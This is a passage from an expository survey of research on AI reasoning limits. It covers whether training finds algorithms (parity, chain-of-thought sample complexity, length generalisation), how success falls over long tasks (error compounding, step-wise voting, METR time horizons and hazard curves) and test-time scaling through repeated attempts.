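A threshold would help with forecasting if measuring it on one model showed where the model's successor would fail. None of the three 2026 studies tests such a prediction. Zhang and colleagues report that the drops differ in location and shape between model families and that researchers have to measure them separately for each model. Larger versions of Google's Gemma 3 were more accurate at every level of complexity, so their curves didn't simply shift right by an amount one could extrapolate.

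A model's accuracy on one task is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. In Chapra and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same estimated reliability per step on the grid task, 0.929 and 0.930, but on the variables task Claude got 71% of all attempts right and Gemini got 30%.

One threshold does seem to carry over between models, since both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro broke down at around eight disks in Tower of Hanoi. But two models could differ several-fold in reliability and still fail within a disk or two of each other. Each added disk doubles the number of moves, so if errors occur at a constant rate, a model with a tenth of the error rate can complete about ten times as many moves but handle only about three more disks. In River Crossing, the threshold carried over less well. Most of the models in the Apple study failed with three pairs,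 but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved that version with little trouble.

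## Does training find the algorithms that a transformer could run?

The proofs about what transformers can compute allow any weights, but developers have to find weights by training, which starts from random values. At each update, gradient descent estimates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on a set of examples, then adjusts all the weights to reduce that error. Weights that solve the problem may exist even though no series of small improvements leads to them.

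### Parity from answers alone

The standard example is a parity problem with a hidden subset. Each input is a string of d bits, and the answer is whether a fixed subset of k of those bits contains an even number of 1s. The learner isn't told which bits are in the subset. Anyone who knows the subset can solve the problem by keeping a running parity of its bits.

There are about 1.8 billion billion ways to choose a subset of 32 bits from 64. A learner that has found 31 of the right bits still answers correctly only half the time, because the missing bit is a 1 half the time. Any two different subsets give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs. A nearly correct guess therefore scores no better than a completely wrong one, and gradient descent has no partial success to build on.

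*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) builds on a bound that makes this precise. If N is the number of possible subsets and F limits the size of the model's gradients, the variance of the gradient across target subsets is at most F²/N. When k is proportional to d, N grows exponentially with d, so a tiny error in the gradient can hide all the information about the subset. The paper extends earlier results to finite training sets, proving that learners that use only gradients with errors like these need many updates to do much better than guessing. The proof allows the errors to be the worst possible ones, but rounding errors in a real computer need not be that bad.

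They then added intermediate results to the training data: the parities of pairs of bits, then of pairs of those pairs, and so on up to the whole subset. To learn the first result, the model only has to find which two of the 64 bits determine it, out of 2,016 possible pairs. Kim and Suzuki proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single update from slightly more than d² examples. This result requires teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier steps during training instead of its own.

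In their experiment with 64 bits, a subset of 32 and 100,000 examples, the model trained only on final answers learned nothing useful, while the one trained with teacher forcing solved the task. A third model saw the correct steps as targets but had to build on its own earlier outputs. Its final answers never improved, because the last step is useless until all the earlier ones work. Blocking later steps until the earlier ones became informative fixed this. The experiment made the task easier by using a feedforward layer that already turned the average of two bits into their parity, so the model only had to learn which positions to attend to.

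### One rule applied T times

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) sets up a general model of learning to reason in steps, rather than studying a single problem such as parity. An unknown rule f takes a text and returns one token. Starting from a prompt, the rule is applied T times, and each new token is added to the end of the text, as in a language model. The last token is the answer. The learner knows a class of rules that includes f and sees examples, which contain the prompt and either all T tokens or only the answer. In both cases, the learner must predict the answer for new prompts of the same kind.

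The sample complexity is the number of examples the learner needs to guarantee an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever rule in the class is true. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, for instance, the learner must have at least a 99% chance of getting at least 95% of new prompts right.

If the class contains finitely many rules, the learner can choose one that reproduces every example. A rule that gives the wrong answer on 10% of prompts has a 0.9ⁿ chance of fitting n examples, which is about one in 38,000 for 100 examples. Because this chance falls exponentially with n, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. It doesn't depend on the number of steps, T, even if the learner never sees the steps, because every step uses the same rule. If each step had its own rule, the number of combinations would be the size of the class to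 the power T, and its logarithm would grow in proportion to T.

For infinite classes, theorists replace the logarithm with the VC dimension, v, which is the largest number of inputs on which the rules in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Joshi and colleagues proved that about v·log T examples are enough when the learner sees full chains. When it sees only the answers, some classes require a number of examples that grows as v·T. A full chain shows the learner every text to which the rule was applied, so n examples involve only nT texts. If the steps are hidden, the learner has to allow for all 2ᵀ sequences that T binary tokens could form.

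*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives an example of how much a chain can reveal. Each rule has its own hidden, infinite sequence of bits. If the text so far matches the start of the sequence, the rule writes the next bit, and otherwise it writes 0. Suppose the sequence starts with 1,000 zeros, the prompts are strings of 1 to 1,000 zeros, and the rule writes T = 1,000 bits after each prompt, the last of which is the answer. Each prompt's answer is a different bit of the sequence, so a learner who sees only answers has to collect these bits one at a time. The full chain for the longest prompt contains all 1,000 of them.

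That paper, published in April 2026, removed T from the bound for full chains but added a factor that can be exponential in v. It also showed that when the learner sees only answers, the number of examples can grow at essentially any rate between constant and linear in T, depending on the class. In July, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) removed the extra factor. In the worst case, learning to reproduce a whole chain takes no more examples, up to a constant, than learning to predict one token, even if a single wrong token counts as failure.

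Li's method is too slow to use. In November, *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reached the same bound for binary tokens with a much simpler method, which trains several predictors on random resamples of the examples and takes a majority vote on each token. A single predictor that fits all the training chains may need about log T times as many examples, because it has to be right at every step. Different predictors tend to make mistakes at different steps, so the majority can be right at all of them. For 99% confidence, the method uses 18 predictors for chains of 1,000 tokens and 28 for chains of a million.

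### When the examples are enough but learning is still hard

Sample complexity measures how many examples learning requires, but not how long it takes. In hidden parity, each example gives one equation about which of the 64 bits belong to the subset, so slightly more than 64 examples usually determine the subset. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, then finds it in about 260,000 (64³) steps. The answers alone therefore contain enough information, and the obstacle is learning from gradients averaged over the examples.

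For other problems, probably no efficient algorithm can learn the rule from final answers alone. Joshi and colleagues considered rules that write 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. About d² examples contain enough information to determine such a rule well from answers alone, however long the chain of bits leading to each answer. But applying the rule repeatedly can simulate the constant-depth threshold circuits of TC⁰, and a fast general method for learning those circuits would also break RSA encryption. When the training data include the full chains, each token gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time. The researchers consider this reduction in computation perhaps the biggest advantage of training on chains.

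The model also applies to Turing machines. A machine with S internal states has a table that lists what to do for each state and symbol. If every token records one step of the machine, the learner can copy the table's entries from the chains. The number of chains needed grows only as S log S, regardless of how long the machine runs. Longer runs only increase the computation needed to process the chains.

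### Tasks with no partial clues

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a measure called globality to predict which tasks a transformer can learn without intermediate steps. A task's globality is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with how often each token occurs in the input, give a usable clue to the answer. A clue is usable if, as the input grows, it weakens no faster than an inverse power of the input's length. The researchers conjecture that ordinary training can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the task's globality stays constant as inputs grow.

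Their test case is a network of 2n points that forms either one large ring or two separate rings of n points each. The model must say whether two given points are connected. If they are, they lie on opposite sides of the large ring. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for n = 7 (14 points) in 100,000 updates, each using 512 new examples. Larger models also needed rapidly more training as n grew. For a variant with three rings, Abbe and colleagues proved that gradient descent from random weights cannot efficiently do better than guessing.

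Networks with random links are easier to learn. A transformer soon passed 80% accuracy on such networks with 24 points, apparently by using clues such as how many links each point had rather than by following routes. A good score on a connectivity task is therefore weak evidence that a model follows routes.

Letting a transformer write a chain of thought doesn't solve the problem by itself. Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to transformers that can write one but get no guidance on what it should contain. When the training data showed the route from one point to the next, the transformer learned the ring task easily, because each step depended on only a few tokens. The globality of parity falls to 2 when the chain of thought includes the running result after each bit.

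But those models did not necessarily learn a method that worked for longer routes. In networks of 24 points, a model trained on pairs 6 links apart was perfect on similar pairs but failed on pairs 12 links apart. The input was the same size, so only the number of steps had changed. Abbe and colleagues fixed this by hiding all but the most recent step from the model, which made it learn a single step that it could repeat.

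### From short problems to long ones

Length generalisation is the ability to solve problems longer than those in the training data. A correct algorithm has this ability automatically, so length generalisation is a natural test of whether a model has learned one.

Early results were discouraging. In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. Training GPT-3 on many products helped with the sizes it was trained on but hardly at all with larger ones. The researchers suggested that transformers match problems to familiar patterns and so cannot learn systematic methods. The multiplication result is long out of date as a measure of ability, since frontier models now handle three-digit products easily, and DeepSeek-R1 was already writing out the schoolbook method when Amiri and colleagues tested it.

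The broader claim was too strong even in 2023. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count from one number to another. When the longest training sequences had at least 60 numbers, the models were nearly perfect on sequences of up to 150. Predicting the next number takes the same few operations at any length, because the model only has to find the last number, check whether it is the end point, and add 1 if it is not.

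Zhou and colleagues used this idea to predict which tasks would generalise. RASP-L is a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer, with no loops or branches and only limited use of positions. Their conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer can compute the right next token at every input length.
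- A short RASP-L program can do the same.
- No shorter program fits the training data but fails on longer inputs.

The third condition depends on the training examples. If every list ended with its largest number, for instance, a program that copied the last item would fit as well as one that found the maximum. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists counting, sorting and copying a sequence without repeats among the tasks on which transformers generalise to longer inputs. Such generalisation is hard to achieve on addition, parity and copying with repeats, which have no known RASP-L program.

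Nobody could prove that a task had no RASP-L program, because the language lacked a complete formal definition. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a related language, C-RASP, whose programs count the positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. A C-RASP program can compute majority by counting the 1s and the 0s and checking which count is larger, but no C-RASP program can compute parity. The kind of transformer covered by the guarantee cannot copy arbitrary strings or add long numbers, because it can pass only about log n bits from the first half of an input to the second, and these tasks need far more. This argument is much like the one about information crossing a cut.

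Huang and colleagues tested the theory on 17 regular languages. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150, counting a string as correct only if every prediction was right. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none existed for the other four. The transformers generalised to the longer strings only on the 13 languages with programs. One of the other four is very simple: it contains the strings whose last symbol other than "e" is a "b". All 17 languages are in TC⁰, so no one could have predicted the difference from membership in that class. The researchers chose their training settings by checking performance at lengths up to 100, so the models' success beyond 50 symbols wasn't entirely unassisted.

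Writing out intermediate steps can help a transformer generalise on a task where it otherwise fails, if each step is simple enough. Abbe and colleagues trained models to work with only the latest step in view. Models trained on 30 bits could then solve parity for 50 or 55 bits, and models trained on 10-digit addition could add 18-digit numbers. With a less natural way of writing the addition problems, training on 4 digits extended to 26. These are large improvements, but the methods still stop working at some length, unlike the algorithms they imitate.

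Huang and colleagues proved that, for suitable tasks, there is some training length beyond which an idealised learner always generalises to inputs twice as long, but they give no way to calculate that length. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), the existing theory still gave no bound on the input lengths or the number of examples needed.

### How real training differs

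Most of these results concern a network that starts with random weights and learns one task. A language model's pretraining data includes textbooks, worked solutions and programs. Asking the model whether a string contains an even number of 1s also tells it the rule, so it doesn't have to discover a hidden subset. It still has to carry out the rule accurately, which the hardness proofs for learning don't address.

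Joshi and colleagues assume that some rule in the class reproduces every training chain exactly, and that the test prompts come from the same source and need chains of the same length. Real training text contains mistakes and many valid ways to reach an answer. Hanneke and colleagues point out that a theorem can have several correct proofs, which would be errors in their model unless they matched the expected one. The guarantee can also fail if no rule in the class fits the data exactly. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser cite a result that, for many training objectives, the error of next-token prediction relative to the best available model must then grow with sequence length.

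In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own chains, so it doesn't fit either kind of training example. It often receives a reward only for the final answer, which resembles learning from answers alone. But a pretrained model already solves some of the problems, and it can learn which steps to repeat from its successful chains. Abbe and colleagues' result on chains without guidance assumes random initial weights, so it doesn't rule this out. Altabaa and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie that rewarding only outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than rewarding each step. The proof only bounds the amount of data, so the computation could still be much harder.

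Huang and colleagues' account of length generalisation replaces gradient descent with an idealised learner. This learner fits every input up to a certain length perfectly and chooses nearly the simplest transformer that does so, by a particular measure of simplicity. Real training uses only a sample of inputs and may stop at a more complicated solution. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) still relies on the same kind of idealised learner, and its guarantees apply only in the limit of ever longer training inputs.

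Even where the assumptions hold, a bound can require too many training examples to be useful. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) derives an error bound for parity that grows linearly with the length of the string when the model writes out steps and exponentially when it doesn't. The paper's general bound also covers functions that combine several small parities. For one such function of 20 bits, the fully proven version of the bound guarantees nothing with fewer than about two billion training examples, although only about a million different inputs exist. Replacing one term with a measured value reduces the requirement to 8,192 examples.

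The simplest bound in Joshi and colleagues' model, which covers finite classes, has the same problem when applied to a large network. A network with 70 billion 16-bit weights has at most 2 to the power of 1.12 trillion possible settings, so the bound would require roughly 16 trillion training examples, each a complete problem, to guarantee an error rate of at most 10%.

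## How does the chance of success fall as a task gets longer?

Training rarely produces an exact copy of an algorithm, so a model that has learned a method still makes occasional mistakes when applying it. Even rare mistakes matter on a long task, and the simplest estimate of their effect takes one line of algebra.

### Independent steps

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and can never repair a mistake. It then gets two steps right with probability p × p, and t steps with probability pᵗ. This is the curve that Chapra and colleagues fitted to their grid and variables tasks. Setting pᵗ equal to a success rate s and taking logarithms gives the length of task the model can complete at that rate:

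t = ln s / ln p

At a 50% success rate, this length is 69 steps if p is 0.99 and 693 steps if p is 0.999. When errors are rare, the length is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model with a tenth of the error rate can complete tasks about ten times as long. The length is shorter if the required success rate is higher. With p at 0.99, the model can complete 22 steps at an 80% success rate, but only one step at 99%.

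Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, argued that language models "are doomed" because the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with its length. His slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), define e as the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

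The algebra is correct, but people dispute whether it describes real models. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

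Dropping the assumption about recovery changes the result most. Miranda instead models a process that moves between two states, on track and off track. Suppose a model goes off track on 1% of steps and, once off track, gets back on 20% of steps. The chance that it is on track then settles at about 95%, however long the text gets. This helps only if the task allows repairs. A model can correct a wrong digit in its chain of thought before it answers, but if a simulator checks every move in a final list, one illegal move ruins the solution.

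Tokens also differ in how likely they are to be wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, while grammar and context almost determine the rest. If a chain of 10,000 tokens has 100 key tokens, each wrong 0.1% of the time, and the others are practically never wrong, the whole chain is right about 90% of the time. If all 10,000 tokens had that error rate, the chain would be right about 0.005% of the time. But if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the length of the chain, the chance of success still falls exponentially, though more slowly.

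The formula also gives grounds for optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps but lets a model finish tasks ten times as long. Progress can therefore seem to slow on a benchmark of short questions while the length of task a model can finish is still growing exponentially.

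### A task that needs no planning

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The researchers supplied both the facts and the plan, so they were testing only whether the model could keep carrying out the plan.

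In the first experiment, open-weight models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters received one word per turn and had to state the new total without reasoning first. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carried-over errors don't explain the fall. One possible cause was the growing length of the text. Another was that the model could see its own earlier mistakes and, having learned to continue text plausibly, made more of them, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

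To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, they replaced the model's previous answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. Adding errors to the history made every one of these models less accurate, including the largest. Asking the models to check their answers didn't fully solve this problem, but removing earlier turns from the context reduced it.

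Reasoning models did not have this weakness. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 that wrote a chain of thought before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task correctly rather than produce the most likely next text. The setup also removes the chains of thought from earlier turns, so the model may treat each turn as a new problem.

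In a last test, the models received all the words at once, and the researchers looked for the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could add up no more than six words. Adding up a long list is in TC⁰, so the limit probably comes from what the models learned rather than from what a single pass can compute. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, GPT-5 would be making about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude about one in 2,000. On a test of single steps, they would score 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference that is easy to miss.

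### Voting on every step

Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts by adding error correction. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models by voting on every step. A program prompts a model for the same step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then moves on to the next step.

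The analysis assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Swapping right and wrong votes throughout any series that ends with the right answer k ahead produces a series that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones, so it is more likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, where p is the chance that one vote is right. This factor is the same for every pair, so it equals the odds that the right answer wins.

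With p at 0.99, the odds that a single vote is correct are 99 to 1. Requiring a lead of three votes raises them to about 970,000 to 1, and each further vote in the required lead, k, multiplies them by 99. The error rate after voting therefore falls exponentially with k. To keep the same chance of finishing a task with twice as many steps, the error rate per step has to halve, which takes only a small, fixed increase in k. So k grows as log t, where t is the number of steps, and the total number of model calls grows as t log t, the same rate as the number of comparisons in merge sort.

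The votes must be on small steps. If a model wrote 1,000 steps at a time with p = 0.99, only about 0.004% of its attempts would be entirely right, and the program would need a huge number of samples before any answer got ahead. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, a million-step task would then cost more than 10,000 times as much as with single-step votes. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that a majority vote on the final total barely increased the number of steps their models could manage.

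Voting also requires a model that is usually right at each step. When the chance p that a single vote is correct is above one half, adding votes drives the chance of error toward zero. If p is below one half at some step and the wrong votes agree, adding votes makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

### A million moves

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length. For each move, a new call received the position of the disks, the previous move and a description of the strategy. It returned the next move and the resulting position. Before the full run, the researchers estimated each candidate model's error rate from a sample of moves. They used these estimates to project the cost and set the required lead, which came to three votes. GPT-4.1 mini was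 the cheapest of the proprietary models. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B would have cost less, but they found OpenAI's service more reliable than the one that ran the open model.

The system completed the puzzle without error. At an error rate of about one in 1,000, a run without voting would have made about 1,000 mistakes. With a lead of three, the formula gives about a 0.1% chance of any mistake in the whole run, provided errors are independent.

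The errors were not completely independent. A few positions were much harder for the model than others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The program also discarded responses that were too long or in the wrong format. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled. Discarding such responses hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which is when voting is most likely to fail.

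In the Apple study, DeepSeek-R1 had broken down on the same puzzle at around eight disks. The strategy in the prompt can't explain the difference, because the models in that study did no better when given an algorithm. Unlike in the Apple study, each call started with the correct position and no long record of earlier moves, and the program could use voting to reject a mistake before it affected anything else.

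However, the researchers had to supply the strategy and the division into single moves in advance, and every move had one correct answer that a program could compare exactly with other votes. Many tasks have neither an obvious division into steps nor a single correct answer. Two good paragraphs or two valid proofs may share hardly any words, and in open-ended work the hardest part is often deciding what the steps are. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with models that divide up the problem themselves, but they leave open which important problems can't be divided this way.

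### Length in human time

Most practical tasks have no set list of steps to count, so METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that took people between one second and 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length. Each AI agent, a model with tools and a program that runs it, then attempted each task about eight times.

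A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it has an estimated chance of success of a stated size, usually 50%. To find it, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve in which the odds of success on a task of length t are

(h/t)ᵝ

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. At t = h the odds are even. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which the model reaches at h divided by 4 to the power 1/β. This is a quarter of h if β is 1, and less if β is smaller. Statisticians call the curve log-logistic.

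OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, measured by how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish much faster. The horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

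Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR points out that both horizons come from the same curve, not separate measurements, and that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on hard tasks can lower a model's estimated 80% horizon. The ratio between the horizons mainly reflects the value of β that best fits all the tasks.

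### Half-lives and falling hazards

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with one adjustable number. He assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that if an agent has made no fatal error so far, its chance of making one in the next minute of the task is always the same. Minutes are measured by how long a person would take to do the task. This is the pᵗ law with human minutes in place of steps, and it gives each agent a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

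Under this law, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He thought the exponential curve fitted the agents roughly as well as METR's curve. It fitted people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

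A ratio between four and six is higher than a constant hazard would produce, which suggests that the hazard falls as the task goes on. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients survive, can model this. It gives the chance of success as exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls over time if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1.

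In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis of METR's data found κ below 1 for every model. The values clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout a task, but κ had changed little.

The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon and a great deal far away from it. These are the predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours:

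| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 minutes | 104 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 20% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 21 minutes | 23 seconds | 25% |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, but Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than the log-logistic curve does. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but he considers 99% horizons very uncertain. METR estimates that measuring them would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% success, so every 99% horizon would come out as zero.

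### One curve, several explanations

A curve of this kind can fall even if the hazard within each task is constant, so it doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. This would happen if, at every length, half the tasks were easier, with a half-life of eight hours, and half were harder, with a half-life of 30 minutes.

| Task length | Easier tasks | Harder tasks | All tasks |
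|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.002% | 25% |

If all the tasks had the same constant hazard, a 58% success rate at one hour would imply 34% at two hours and about 1% at eight. The average falls much more slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the hazard declines. Ord warned of this effect in a 2025 footnote.

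Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved a formal version of this warning. Any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards. Zhao then let the hazard within each task follow a Weibull curve with shape parameter κ, and let task difficulty have any distribution, provided it was the same at every task length. The observed curve is then compatible with every κ from β upward. A curve with β = 0.8 could come from tasks whose hazard falls slightly, stays constant or rises steeply. An 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon corresponds to β between 1 and about 0.8, so METR's curves can't rule out a rising hazard, however many tasks METR adds.

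### What repeated runs add

Running an agent several times on the same task shows how consistent it is, which the curve does not. If an agent succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks, it may have an even chance on each one, or it may always solve half of them and always fail the rest. Two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. Real agents are somewhere in between. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its two-hour horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

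Zhao showed how to use this agreement between runs to tell whether the hazard rises or falls within a task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are exactly as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. In the mixture above, the chance that both one-hour runs succeed is the average of 92% squared and 25% squared, or 45%, which is also the chance that a single two-hour run succeeds. If the hazard rises within a task, the second hour of a two-hour task is riskier than the first, so two one-hour runs are as risky as a single run of less than two hours. If the hazard falls, the equivalent single run is longer than two hours.

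Applying this to METR's public data, Zhao found no model whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. In the older release of the data, the five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes all had intervals on the side of a rising hazard. This held even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, to avoid counting a shared technical fault as agreement. The results are less clear in the newer release, which has 228 tasks. Zhao could compare runs from different batches for five strong models, and the results for three of them pointed to a rising hazard. The results for none of the ten strong models did so when Zhao compared all pairs of runs but included only tasks on which METR had timed people.

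These results weaken the case for Ord's revised view but do not establish the opposite. They hold only if the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and METR's decisions to repeat runs were unrelated to the outcomes. They also treat a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour, an assumption that METR's data cannot test because no task appears at two lengths. An apparently rising hazard could mean only that difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a human needs.

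Independent evidence suggests that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, modeled difficulty as a flexible curve instead of assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount. Their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the usual method. It was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. An agent's hazard per human minute would therefore seem to drop in the flat stretch even if nothing changed as the agent worked.

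To find out what happens within a task, researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths. The running-sum experiment did this for a very simple task, and the risk of error rose during a run for models that answered without reasoning. Zhao suggests doing the same with realistic tasks by repeatedly running agents on longer and longer opening portions of each task, and planting errors in some runs to measure how often the agents recover.

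## How much does more computation at inference improve answers?

A mistake on a long task matters less if there is computation left to try again. Test-time scaling covers several ways of using that computation. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Hariri, Chen and colleagues sort them by where the extra tokens go. A model can write one longer chain of thought, where an early misunderstanding persists unless the model notices and corrects it. It can make many complete, independent attempts, with the final answer chosen by a vote, a test or another model. Or a program can search over partial solutions, dropping unpromising chains before they finish and extending the rest.

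### Many attempts at one problem

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt at a problem has probability p of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, this chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 459. When p is small, the number of attempts needed to reach a given chance is roughly proportional to 1/p. The average of this chance over a set of problems is called coverage, or pass@k.

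*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that if the right answer is more likely than any other by a margin Δ, on the order of 1/Δ attempts are enough for a perfect checker to find it, and that in the worst case the number can't be much smaller. Voting takes more attempts if the two leading answers are both common, because the number of votes needed to tell two nearly equal frequencies apart grows as 1/Δ².

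*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, succeeded on 0.02% of its attempts at competitive programming problems but solved 7.1% of the problems at least once. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The models are long out of date, but how their coverage grew with more attempts is still informative.

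Putting the average success rate into the formula greatly overestimates coverage. If Gemma-2B had a 0.02% chance of solving each programming problem on any one attempt, 10,000 attempts would solve 86% of them. The estimate is too high because the model solves a few problems fairly often and many others almost never.

### Why a benchmark follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of coverage often follows an approximate power law in the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this puzzling because the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially, while the average over problems falls much more slowly.

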